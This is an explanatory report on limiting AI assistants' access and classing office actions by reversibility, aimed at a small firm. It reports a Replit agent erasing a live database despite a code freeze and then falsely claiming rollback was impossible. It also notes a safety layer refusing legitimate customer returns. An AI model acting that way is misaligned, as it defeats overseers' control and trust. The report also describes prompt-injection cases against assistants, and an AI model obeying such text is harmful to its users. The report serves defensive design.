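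AgenTRIM restricts which tools the model is offered at each step. Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a similar system in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. An assistant that is only summarising an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete, so their system hides those tools while the assistant reads. It reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has confirmed a detail like the recipient. In their tests, this stopped injected calls to hidden tools, but the protection collapsed when the researchers let the email supply the confirmation. Hiding tools also doesn't help once a tool is visible, so an assistant with permission to send one reminder could still put the wrong content in it.

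In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend a related design in which the assistant writes its full list of steps before it reads anything from outside, and the software then supplies only the tool for the current step. A hidden instruction can't add a step, though it can still corrupt the text that passes from one step to the next. The drawback is that the assistant can't respond to anything unexpected unless it makes a new plan.

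PAuth is the most precise of these systems and requires the most from other companies. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a scope can permit transfers but can't limit that permission to a single transfer of $100 to Bob. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because an assistant asked to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 cap.

Under PAuth, each service receives the user's request and works out which calls to expect. Suppose the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, and Citi signs the balance so that the assistant can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase lets the assistant pay $100 but asks the user before allowing $101.

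In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. With only 100 legitimate tasks tested, the true refusal rate could still be about 3%. The results also assume that the user has made an unambiguous request and reviewed it carefully. "Chase the overdue invoices" is too vague, so the bookkeeper would have to write something closer to a contract. The accounting service would also need to run PAuth.

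The table compares the four systems. The entries for Progent and PAuth are mainly test results, while those for MiniScope and AgenTRIM follow from how those systems work.

| System | Attacks it stops | Legitimate calls it may refuse | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Calls that need a scope outside the approved set | Calls the plan did not foresee | Approving a set of permissions |
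| Progent | Nearly all: success fell to 1.0% and 3.9% | Calls no rule covers, though usefulness held up in tests | Approving enlargements, 6% of updates in one test |
| AgenTRIM | Calls to tools not offered at that step | Steps that need a tool it has withheld | Dealing with tasks that stall for lack of a tool |
| PAuth | All 634 in its test | None of 100 tasks in its test | Writing an exact request and answering a prompt about any other call |

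These results don't show whether Progent or PAuth is better, because the researchers used different attacks and measured different things. The 634 calls were altered versions of legitimate ones, whereas the attacks on Progent had to fool an assistant first.

Narrow permissions for each task could also reduce the damage from a stolen token. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers list the actions each task may take and the items it may use, and the service checks every call against that list. In one version, they also tie the token to a secret key. The service refused a token that arrived without the key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

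### Elastic least privilege

None of these systems shows the assistant what its access costs. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose a running price for access that the assistant can see and separate software enforces. The proposal is untested. The figures below use settings the researchers chose for illustration, and the paper's examples come from a short simulation.

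The assistant starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a maximum that the owner has set in advance. Each extra grant is temporary. With the illustrative settings, extra read access lasts up to 60 minutes and extra write access up to 20, because the researchers rate writing as three times as powerful as reading. Baseline access doesn't draw on the assistant's budget of 600 units, but every minute of extra access does. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, and if it reaches zero, the assistant loses all its extra access.

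The price rises as the assistant approaches a dangerous combination. The researchers take the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate with the outside. They multiply the price by

s = 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the three properties that the session already has. With one property, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. A third would make φ equal to 1, and the formula would divide by zero, so the software refuses the request whatever the budget.

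Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has the first property because its baseline access includes reading customers' email. It then asks to read the ledger, which is sensitive, so s becomes 3. Reading has a power of 1, so this access uses 3 × 1 = 3 units a minute, which is less than the refill. Suppose the assistant also asks to tag invoices. The tags stay inside the firm, so they don't count as the third property and s stays at 3. The total power rises to 1 + 3 = 4, and the assistant now uses 3 × 4 = 12 units a minute. Keeping both kinds of access for 20 minutes uses 240 units, while giving them up after six minutes uses 72. A surcharge for repeated requests would add a little.

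If a hidden instruction now makes the assistant try to send email outside the firm, the software blocks the attempt. It continues to block such email after access to the ledger ends, because the session may still contain what the assistant read there. The session keeps its properties until the software discards the session's contents.

In the researchers' simulated attack, an injected instruction makes a coding assistant request one private repository after another. The budget stops it after eight, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 others instead of 22 separate prompts. The budget doesn't prevent the leak, because the assistant could publish the first private file within seconds. Only the ban on combining all three properties stops that. For a small firm, the ban may be the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't require any prices.

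The main uncertainty is whether models respond to prices at all. The October label test, which the proposal's three authors helped to run, is partly encouraging, because showing costs changed which tools models tried first. But those costs were fixed numbers that did not draw on a budget, and most models only delayed using the powerful tool. The proposal also requires all of the assistant's actions to pass through the software that issues its access. A firm whose assistant uses connectors from several vendors has no such single point of control.

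### What a small firm can buy or copy

Progent can be added to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which are toolkits programmers use to build their own assistants. A firm with a developer could experiment with it, but one that only subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude generally cannot add it.

Some services already offer a simpler version of temporary access. For example, GitHub can issue an app tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the Model Context Protocol recommends that connectors start with minimal permissions and request more when they need them. Before buying a connector, a firm can ask whether it does this or requests all its permissions at the start.

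Using separate assistants for reading and writing is the easiest idea to copy. The reading assistant, which staff use for everyday questions, can search mail and files but can't change or send anything, and its web access is off. The writing assistant can write only in the few places a particular job requires, and it doesn't read text from outsiders. The two need separate tokens, ideally under separate accounts. If they share a broad token, the separation depends entirely on the assistants' own settings.

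Product settings can make it hard to give the reader and the writer different tools. On Claude's Team plan, for instance, blocking a tool blocks it for everyone, so a firm that uses Claude as its reader may need to put the writer in another product. The writer may not need to be an AI system, since many accounting packages can send standard reminders themselves.

The firm can divide the invoice job in the same way, using two sessions:

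1. The first session reads customers' email but can't open the ledger, browse the web or send anything. For each invoice number, it reports whether the customer disputes the bill and when they have promised to pay.
2. The bookkeeper checks this list and copies it into a second session, which can read the ledger and save drafts but can't read email. It takes the customers' addresses from the ledger.

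The list should contain only invoice numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, because a comments column could carry a hidden instruction from the first session to the second. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an automated version of this arrangement, in which one model handles the untrusted text and passes only structured data to another. Parkinson and colleagues warn that the protection from starting a new session disappears if that session regains the same dangerous properties. This could easily happen in Outlook, where the scope for saving drafts also allows the assistant to read mail, so the firm would have to switch off the reading tools separately.

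A firm can also grant temporary access by hand. If the assistant needs the payroll summaries once a month, someone can share that folder with the assistant's account in the morning and set a calendar reminder to revoke access in the evening. This suits occasional jobs, but it would be tiresome to repeat every day, so access for daily jobs should be permanent. Under the elastic proposal, the owner considers making frequently requested access permanent and removing permanent access that goes unused. A twelve-person firm could do the same using a short list of what the assistant has needed over the past few months.

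## Which actions can be undone

Even with narrow access, a useful assistant has to change things, and some of its changes will be wrong. A firm that wants to limit unsupervised work to actions it can undo first needs to know which actions those are. An action's name often doesn't show whether it can be undone. "Delete" may leave a file in the trash for a month, while "add to calendar" may show a customer a confidential project name within seconds.

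### Five classes of action

In the November preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort an assistant's actions into five "Reversibility Classes". The examples here come from the bookkeeper's work.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the assistant | Listing unpaid invoices |
| Restorable | The firm can put back exactly what was there before | Saving a draft reminder |
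| Compensable | A known further step reaches a result the firm accepts, at a bounded cost | Recording an invoice in the ledger by mistake, then voiding it, which leaves an unused invoice number |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Emptying the trash |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the result | Emailing the list of debtors to a stranger |

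Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible, and this "hard to recover" class matters in a small firm. After someone empties the trash, the bookkeeper can't get a file back, but the owner, if available, may be able to. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to access rights and passwords in this class.

The classes describe how far a firm can undo an action, not how much harm the action does. Permanently deleting last year's lunch menu is irreversible but harmless. A mistaken batch of invoices is easy to void, but staff may have already spent a morning working from the wrong totals.

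An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect. Saving a file is normally restorable, but it is irreversible if the folder automatically emails each new file to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi treat any action their software doesn't recognise as irreversible until someone has checked it. They also assume that the tool does what the assistant asked, so the classes don't cover a faulty connector.

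### Three conditions for putting things back

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if a full record of the prior state exists, an actor can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the assistant raises a customer's credit limit from £5,000 to £50,000 by mistake. If the log shows only that the limit changed at 10:14, nobody has a record of the old figure. If the log includes the old figure but only the owner can change credit limits, the bookkeeper can't restore it. If the customer has meanwhile ordered £30,000 of roof tiles, correcting the limit doesn't cancel the order.

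A firm can often meet the first condition itself by saving a copy before the change, for instance by exporting the customer list before the assistant edits it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, such a copy makes a change count as restorable only if the software confirms that the copy exists before the change goes ahead. If the copying fails, the action returns to its stricter class. Restoring a file from a copy also does not undo other effects of the edit, such as a payment or an email that it triggered.

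### A dozen or so office actions

The table applies these criteria to common office actions. Where it gives a period, the period is Google's.

| Action | Likely class | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Save a new draft | Restorable | Someone can delete it before anyone sends it |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Gmail allows at most 30 seconds to cancel |
| Archive an email | Restorable | The message stays in the mailbox |
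| Move an email or file to the trash | Restorable for 30 days | Nobody empties the trash sooner |
| Delete an email or file permanently | Hard to recover, then irreversible | An administrator has 25 days |
| Edit an internal file | Restorable while the old version exists | Older versions of uploaded files may go after 30 days or 100 newer versions |
| Give a colleague access to a file | Hard to recover | The colleague may already have read it |
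| Give an outsider access to a file | Irreversible | Withdrawing access doesn't recall copies |
| Add a private calendar entry | Restorable | Nobody else can see the calendar |
| Invite outside guests | Irreversible | They can see the entry straight away |
| Update a customer record | Restorable if someone saved the old values | No outsider has acted on the new ones |
| Issue an invoice | Compensable as to the money | A credit note cancels the amount, but the customer has read the invoice |
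| Refund a customer | Hard to recover | The customer has to agree to pay again |
| Pay a supplier | Hard to recover or irreversible | Whether the payment has settled, and who received it |

A deleted email stays in the trash for 30 days, and an administrator can then restore it for another 25, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. The message is therefore recoverable for about 55 days if nobody touches the trash. If the assistant permanently deletes it on the first day, only the administrator's 25 days remain.

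The 25-day recovery period may not apply to email that an assistant permanently deletes. Google's *Method*, the developers' page for the call that does this, warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. But Google's guide for administrators says they can restore mail that a user permanently deleted in the past 25 days. Both may be correct, since the assistant that made the call can't reverse it but an administrator might be able to. A firm shouldn't rely on this recovery until someone has tried it with a test message.

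Google Workspace administrators can't restore deleted drafts. Saving a draft is about the safest thing an assistant can do in a mailbox, but deleting one may permanently erase an hour of the owner's work. An assistant that tidies the drafts folder could easily do more lasting damage than one that tidies the inbox.

Gmail users can choose to have 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel a message after pressing "Send", according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells staff there is no other way to recall a message. The "Undo" button appears on the screen of the person who just sent the message, so it offers little protection when an assistant sends mail through a connector at night.

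Google Drive may permanently delete an old version of a file such as a PDF or an image after 30 days or once there are 100 newer versions, unless someone marks that version "Keep forever", according to Google's *Check activity & file versions*. The 100-version limit could matter more with an assistant than with a person, because an assistant that uploads a new version after every small correction might reach it in an afternoon, and Drive could then delete the last good version. Google Docs, Sheets and Slides have a separate version history.

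Microsoft's recycle bins, accounting packages, customer databases and payment services each have their own rules for undoing actions. The deadline for undoing an accounting entry may also depend on whether the firm has closed the month, and the deadline for reversing a payment may depend on how the customer paid. The owner can list the services the assistant can write to, look up the current recovery period for each, and note who can perform the recovery.

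### Emails, refunds and payments

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes in *Revisable by Design* and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate delivery of content to an outsider as irreversible, even if someone could later delete the stored message.

The sources disagree about how to classify sending an email partly because they have different mistakes in mind. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds partway through a task, and a second email can correct a due date, though it can't undo the disclosure of a list of debtors. Software that checks only for a "send email" call usually can't distinguish between these mistakes, so the stricter class is safer when the model writes the text. But if ordinary software puts a due date into a fixed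 template and takes the address from the ledger, the likely mistakes are a wrong date or a reminder to someone who has already paid, and "compensable" seems a fair label for those.

Refunds are easy to misclassify as reversible because they usually correct another mistake. If the firm has charged a customer twice, a refund offsets the second charge. But if the assistant refunds the wrong customer, the firm has to ask that customer for the money back, and the customer may refuse. Waghmare and Sufi caution that having a refund function doesn't show that the cost of a mistake is limited.

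Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible. This may be too strict for a duplicate payment to a supplier the firm has dealt with for years, who will probably return it or credit the account. It is about right if a forged invoice has led the assistant to pay a fraudster. The assistant's software receives much the same call in both cases, so a firm should assume the worse case.

### A private calendar entry and one with guests

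A call's arguments can change its class. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to put "discuss Harlow's late payments" on the calendar for Thursday at ten. If the entry has no guests and nobody else can see the calendar, it is restorable, because the bookkeeper can delete it.

If the assistant adds someone at Harlow as a guest, the same tool also puts the entry on that person's calendar. Google's *Create events* explains that a new event appears on the main Google calendar of everyone on the guest list. The bookkeeper can delete the event, which removes it from the guests' calendars, but the person at Harlow may already have read its title.

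Another argument, sendUpdates, controls notifications. According to Google's *Events*, it can notify all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. Google warns that some emails may go out even when the setting is "nobody", and the entry still appears on guests' Google calendars, so the argument to check is the guest list.

Google keeps deleted calendar events for 30 days, but guests must reply to the invitation again after someone restores one, according to Google's *Delete an event*. This is trivial for a meeting with one colleague, but for a site visit with fifteen contractors, the firm would have to chase fifteen replies, and some contractors may have taken other work that day.

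Waghmare and Sufi's software first classifies each tool by its broadest effect. A rule can then lower the class for calls whose arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. The calendar tool, for example, would start as irreversible, and a rule could classify a call as restorable when the guest list is empty. If the guest list is missing from the call or doesn't fit the rule, the call is still treated as irreversible.

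They advise basing such rules on what is known to be safe. Their example is a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data but can trigger functions that change it. Calendar rules can fail in a similar way. A rule that rejects only addresses outside the firm would allow "projects@" at the firm's own domain, even if that address forwards to two customers. Requiring an empty guest list would prevent this.

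### Do people agree on the classes?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to assistants. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. This suggests that allowing an assistant to take only reversible actions would rule out most tools that change anything, although the count doesn't show how often a small firm would use each one.

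To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 labeled restorable in the draft. He left two Stripe payment tools unrated because he lacked enough evidence of how they worked. For the other 148, his ratings matched the draft for 75 (50.7%), were stricter for 67, and were more lenient for 6.

The disagreements were concentrated in the classes between "no effect" and "irreversible":

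| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 31 tools labelled "restorable", only one kept its label. Sufi moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. This matters because a firm would rely on the "restorable" label when letting an assistant work unsupervised.

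The review is weak evidence about which label was right. Sufi is one of the preprint's two authors, and for 139 of his 148 ratings he approved an AI system's proposals in batches, so the stricter ratings may partly reflect a cautious AI system. At least one proposal was wrong because it labelled a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option to write a file.

The reasons for the disagreements are more useful than the percentage. The ratings and the draft differed over whether to assume an outsider might see a change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. An owner and a bookkeeper could disagree about the same things. Writing the assumption next to the class, as in "restorable, because only we can open this folder", helps whoever later shares the folder with a customer see that the assumption no longer holds.

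### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing a change restore what was there before. Their first experiment examines a problem that can affect any shared file. Suppose the assistant changes a paragraph in a price list at ten o'clock, a colleague edits the list at eleven, and someone notices the assistant's mistake at noon.

They tried three recovery methods on four small text files. All four files gave the same result in each case.

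| Method | Nobody edited later | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Original restored | Colleague's work lost | Colleague's work lost |
| Restore only if nobody has edited since | Original restored | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |
| Three-way merge | Original restored | Assistant's edit removed, colleague's kept | Left for a person to resolve |

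A three-way merge compares the file before the assistant's edit, just after it, and as it stands now. The first two versions show what the assistant changed, so the software can reverse only that change in the current file. If a colleague has since edited the same line, the software can't safely resolve the conflict automatically, so it leaves the decision to a person.

When most people say "going back to the earlier version", they mean restoring the whole file, which overwrote the colleague's edits whenever the colleague had made any. Google Drive reduces the damage by keeping newer versions of uploaded files when someone restores an old one. Google says that a person who rolls back too far can find the overwritten edits in the file's version history. But someone has to notice that the colleague's edits are missing and copy them back.

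The experiments with SQLite, a small database program, are closer to updating customer records. The database made each update permanent before the tool reported back, so the usual "rollback" command had nothing left to reverse. Saving the old value first and restoring it conditionally did work. With a phone number, for example, the software would restore the old number only if the record still contained the one the assistant had entered. This method restored the right record without affecting a later change to a different one, and if someone had since changed the same record, it left the newer value in place.

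In another database test, the assistant created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery, even though the colleague's row was lost.

Programmers use Git to record successive versions of a project, called commits. After an ordinary commit, Git's documented undo restored everything the researchers measured. When the assistant committed partway through merging two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is pending. When a colleague had added a later commit, the command to go back one step removed that commit instead of the assistant's. Few building-supplies firms use Git, but "undo the last change" can fail in the same way in any shared system if the assistant's change is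 no longer the last.

Some assistants also work through a web browser, where they can close a tab that contains a half-written form. The researchers tried to recover such drafts in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome), Firefox and Safari. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It did not restore unsaved text in a rich text editor, which allows formatting, in any of the three. If the page had saved the text to the browser's persistent storage after every keystroke, all three recovered it. The researchers ran the Safari tests differently, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference.

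All of these experiments used made-up files on the researchers' own machines. In the file and database tests, changes were made one after another, so the results don't cover two people saving at the same moment. The researchers chose cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can disprove a claim that a given undo command always works, but a firm can't use them to estimate how often recovery would succeed in Google Drive or its accounting package.

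Most jobs involve a series of actions, so someone also has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the assistant has sent six reminders when the bookkeeper decides that customers less than 14 days late shouldn't get one. The third reminder is the first to break this new rule. Zhai and colleagues propose a method that would keep the first two, undo or offset everything from the third onwards, and then replan the rest of the job. In their tests with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over and threw away roughly one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

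Like restoring a whole file, that method also offsets later steps that were fine, so the last three customers would get a correction even if they were months behind. Zhai and colleagues' other advice is easier for a firm to follow. They suggest leaving irreversible steps until last, since even a better model can't unsend an email. If the assistant had drafted all six reminders before sending any, the bookkeeper could have deleted the ones that weren't needed.

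### Why an undo button is not enough

A deletion can be undone only if someone notices the mistake before the recovery period ends. Suppose the firm reviews the assistant's deletions every T days and can recover files for W days, where W is shorter than T. If a mistake is equally likely on any day and each review finds every mistake, the firm can recover W/T of the wrongly deleted files. With a review every 90 days and 30 days in the trash, that is only a third. Adding the 25 days in which an administrator can still restore files raises the share to 55/90, or about 61%. If nobody looks for a missing contract until the annual accounts, the chance of recovering it is 55/365, or about 15%.

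The assistant may also be able to empty the trash that staff rely on to recover deleted items. Google's *Method* page for emptying the trash in Drive describes a single call that permanently deletes everything in a user's trash. A connector with Drive's full read-and-write scope can make that call. An assistant told to "free up some space" might do so without any attacker involved, permanently deleting files that staff had binned by accident. Anyone who can edit a Google calendar can likewise permanently delete the events in its trash.

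Files are much harder to recover once the trash has been emptied. According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, an administrator must restore everything the user deleted within a range of dates, rather than a single file. The files may take several days to reappear, and the restoration stops if the firm runs out of storage. The user then has to share each restored item again before colleagues can open it. Recovery is of limited use if the firm needs the files sooner, for example to run payroll.

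Large numbers of small changes can be just as slow to reverse. Google's tool for rolling back many files at once, which is still in beta, covers the last 25 days but doesn't let the user choose individual files. It also excludes files made in Google's own apps, such as Docs and Slides. If an assistant rewrites the payment terms in 300 Google documents, someone may have to restore each one separately from its version history. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours, even though every edit can be undone. A cap of ten edits a day would limit the work of undoing each day's edits to twenty minutes.

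None of these tools can recall a disclosure, such as a salary review that a customer has already downloaded from a shared folder.

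## Setting the boundary between automatic and approved actions

When a firm decides which actions its assistant should take alone, it has to consider whether it can undo them, who sees the result, how far a mistake can spread, and how soon anyone would spot it. Reversibility alone doesn't settle the question, because an edit that is easy to reverse once can be a burden to reverse hundreds of times. And a wrong delivery date probably does too little harm to justify checking every message, even though the firm can't take it back once a customer has read it.

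Each action can fall into one of four groups: the assistant takes it automatically, takes it automatically and notifies someone, waits for approval each time, or can't take it at all.

### Four questions for each action

The owner lists every tool that can change something or send something out, and answers four questions about each. The answers should cover the worst call the tool would accept, because the model sets its details.

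1. Can the firm restore what was there before? Someone needs a record of the old state and the authority to put it back, and should have tried it at least once. Without these, the action needs approval or a block, unless a mistake has a small, known cost.
2. Does the action reach an outsider? Calendar guests count, and so does anyone who can open the folder where the assistant saves a file. If it does, a person approves each one. The main exception is a message for which ordinary software fixes both the recipient and the wording.
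3. How many records or how much money could the assistant touch before anyone looks? If the total is more than the firm would accept, the action needs a lower cap or approval.
4. Would someone notice a mistake before the undo window closes? If mistakes show up in normal work, the action can be automatic. If they would stay hidden, someone has to receive a notice and read it in time. If nobody will, the action needs approval.

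The third answer is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days between checks and the time it takes to fix one mistake. Suppose the assistant may edit 20 customer records a day, the bookkeeper checks them every Friday, and each correction takes three minutes. If every edit in a five-day week is wrong, the corrections take 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 minutes, or five hours. An owner who will accept at most two hours can lower the cap to eight edits a day or have the bookkeeper check every second day.

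After these questions, the firm still has to choose between requiring approval and blocking the action. Approval works when a person can judge the action from what the prompt displays. The bookkeeper can compare a reminder with an invoice, but a request to empty the trash may not list the files in it. A block also suits jobs that people rarely need an assistant to do, such as changing mailbox settings, since doing them by hand takes little work. Most firms should withhold Google's separate scope for editing Gmail settings and filters, because a filter keeps acting on new mail after the task is over.

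Applied to the building-supplies firm, with invented caps, the questions might give these results:

| Action | Can the firm restore it? | Does it reach an outsider? | Most it can touch | Would someone notice in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reminder | Yes | No | 30 a day | Yes, when the bookkeeper sends it | Automatic |
| Correct a phone number in a customer record | Yes, from a saved copy | No | 8 a day | Not until someone rings it | Automatic with notice |
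| Move old email to the trash | Yes, for 30 days | No | 50 a day | Perhaps not | Automatic with notice |
| Send a delivery date in fixed wording to the stored address | No | Yes | One order per message | The customer may complain | Automatic with notice |
| Send a reminder that the model wrote | No | Yes | One customer per message | Too late | Approval each time |
| Refund a customer | Only if the customer agrees | Yes | £40 each | Perhaps at the month end | Approval each time |
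| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | No, until the firm pays | Every later payment | Often too late | Blocked |
| Empty the trash | Not reliably | No | Everything in it | Often too late | Blocked |

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a stricter policy for their five classes. The assistant acts freely only when an action has no effect. It notifies someone after a restorable action and asks before a compensable one, unless the firm has approved a budget in advance. Actions that are hard to recover from need approval every time, and the assistant never takes an irreversible action on its own. Under this policy, the bookkeeper would get a notice for every draft, which adds little when the drafts are waiting in the mailbox. The delivery message would need approval because Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible. A firm that answers 60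 such questions a day may reasonably choose the looser rule, provided the wording is fixed.

### An instruction is not a limit

Writing these decisions into the assistant's instructions doesn't enforce them. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software-building service Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. Its user had repeatedly told it that a code freeze was in force, meaning that it should change nothing. As UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* point out, the freeze existed only in words. The agent's credentials still worked on the live database, so the command went through.

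The agent also told its user that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. A firm should therefore test recovery itself instead of asking the assistant. For the same reason, a notice generated from the log of the service that made the change is more reliable than one the assistant writes.

The connected service usually won't ask for confirmation either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of tools from 1,000 repositories of MCP software, estimates that for about 90% of the tools that can destroy something, the server carries out the call without its own confirmation step. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on a close check of only 40 repositories. The audit also counted as destructive some actions that others might call harmless, such as renaming a project. Even so, a firm should assume that any pause has to come from the assistant's own settings or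 from software between the assistant and the service.

### Techniques that move an action inside the envelope

Many actions that need approval have a weaker form that doesn't. The firm can often get most of the benefit from the weaker form, as long as something other than the model keeps the model to that form.

If the assistant drafts messages instead of sending them, they stay inside the firm until a person sends them. In Outlook, the access token can block the assistant from sending, even from shared mailboxes such as "accounts@", according to *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a page on Merill's reference site. In Gmail, only the assistant's own settings can block it. This safeguard fails if a second connector can send messages, or if the bookkeeper gets used to good drafts and sends one without reading it. The Outlook permission also allows deletion, so the firm should switch off the delete tool.

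Moving mail to the trash instead of deleting it leaves time to notice a mistake. Gmail's gmail.modify scope enforces this, but the protection only works if someone checks the trash before it empties.

A delay before sending works only if the mail service or a separate queue holds the message, because a hidden instruction can make the model skip a wait that it controls itself. During the delay, staff can withdraw the message as easily as a draft, but if nobody checks the queue, the message goes out without approval. UT Austin's slides advise programmers never to treat an operator's absence as "implied permission". A one-hour delay is unlikely to help when the assistant writes a message at five on a Friday. Delays are therefore best for messages that the firm could tolerate sending unreviewed, such as the fixed delivery notice, where an hour gives staff a chance to catch a wrong date.

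Saving a copy first can make an edit reversible if separate software makes and confirms the copy. An assistant told to save the copy itself may skip the step. The copy should also be stored where the assistant can't write, or the same mistake could destroy both versions. Most small firms can manage a cruder version, a nightly export to a folder the assistant can't access, though restoring from it loses any changes staff made since the last export.

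Caps on the number and value of actions limit the damage when an action goes wrong repeatedly. The accounting service, the payment service or the connector has to do the counting, because a model that keeps its own count can lose track or restart from zero in a new session. A cap on each action can fail if the assistant splits one large action into several small ones. With a £40 limit on each refund and no daily cap on the total, a hidden instruction could get the assistant to pay out £2,000 in 50 refunds.

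A firm can enforce a list of permitted recipients with a rule in the mail system or a setting in the connector. These controls don't restrict what the message contains, so the assistant could still send one permitted customer another customer's prices. The list can also grow in ways the owner doesn't expect. If the assistant may email only the addresses stored in the customer records, but may also edit those records, it can add any address to the list. A firm that uses stored addresses as its list should stop the assistant from changing them.

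### What an approval should cover

If none of these techniques works, a person has to approve the action. The approval should cover one exact action, including the recipient, the amount and the content. Suppose that at 10:00 the bookkeeper approves a reminder to Harlow for £1,200, and Harlow pays at 10:20. If the assistant sends the reminder at 11:00, it does what the bookkeeper approved, but Harlow no longer owes the money.

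UT Austin's slides describe software that avoids this. It prepares the complete action, takes a digital fingerprint of it and attaches the approval to that fingerprint. The approval works once and, in the example, expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks again that the facts the person relied on are still true, in this case that the invoice is still unpaid. If anything has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request.

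A small firm usually can't add this to an assistant it rents. But it can get some of the same protection by approving each reminder shortly before it goes out, instead of approving "chase everyone" the night before.

### AWS's three tiers

Vendors and researchers have published several schemes for drawing the boundary. The simplest is in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for companies that build their own agents. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own and medium-risk actions while an operator is kept informed. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval.

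AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. The gateway sits between the agent and its tools, so the model can't bypass it. AWS also recommends a time limit for each approval request. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. A twelve-person firm may not have a second reviewer, so the default matters more. For an invoice reminder, the safe default is not to send it, which means the customer hears a day later.

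The guidance doesn't define "medium-risk", so two owners could follow it and put the same action in different tiers. The four questions are meant to fill that gap with things an owner can check, such as how long a recovery period lasts.

### POLAR's search for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the owner's judgement with a software search. Before the assistant takes an action, the software looks for other actions that would reverse it. This relies on a person having listed in advance which tool undoes which, under what conditions and with what loss.

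Each step in the way back gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores whatever confidence w the list's author has in it. A step that only compensates scores

φ = w × (1 − loss)

An irreversible action, or one with an effect outside the system, scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and in the main tests the software blocked anything below 0.80.

Suppose the assistant is set to tag an invoice and then issue it. Removing the tag is an exact reversal, so it scores 1. Voiding the invoice, with a confidence of 0.95 and an assumed loss of 0.10, scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the sequence scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If issuing the invoice also emails the customer, that step scores 0 and the software blocks the whole sequence. These figures are invented, and a different assumed loss could change the decision. With a loss of 0.20, voiding the invoice would score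 0.76.

Kang and colleagues tested the software on simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six models. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline jobs, where the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. Results were poor on the shop jobs, where the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software often refused returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

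It isn't clear that the search itself helped. In one comparison, the researchers removed nearly all the ways the software could find to undo changes for the airline, so it refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Each version had its own baseline run, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that searching works better than refusing almost everything. The tests measured completed tasks, not harm, so they can't show whether the refusals prevented any harm.

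The shop results suggest that if a small firm's assistant refuses every action it can't reverse, it will refuse much of what customers want. Such actions usually belong under "approval each time". Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for confirmation instead of refusing, but they have no reliable results for it.

### The Irreversibility Budget

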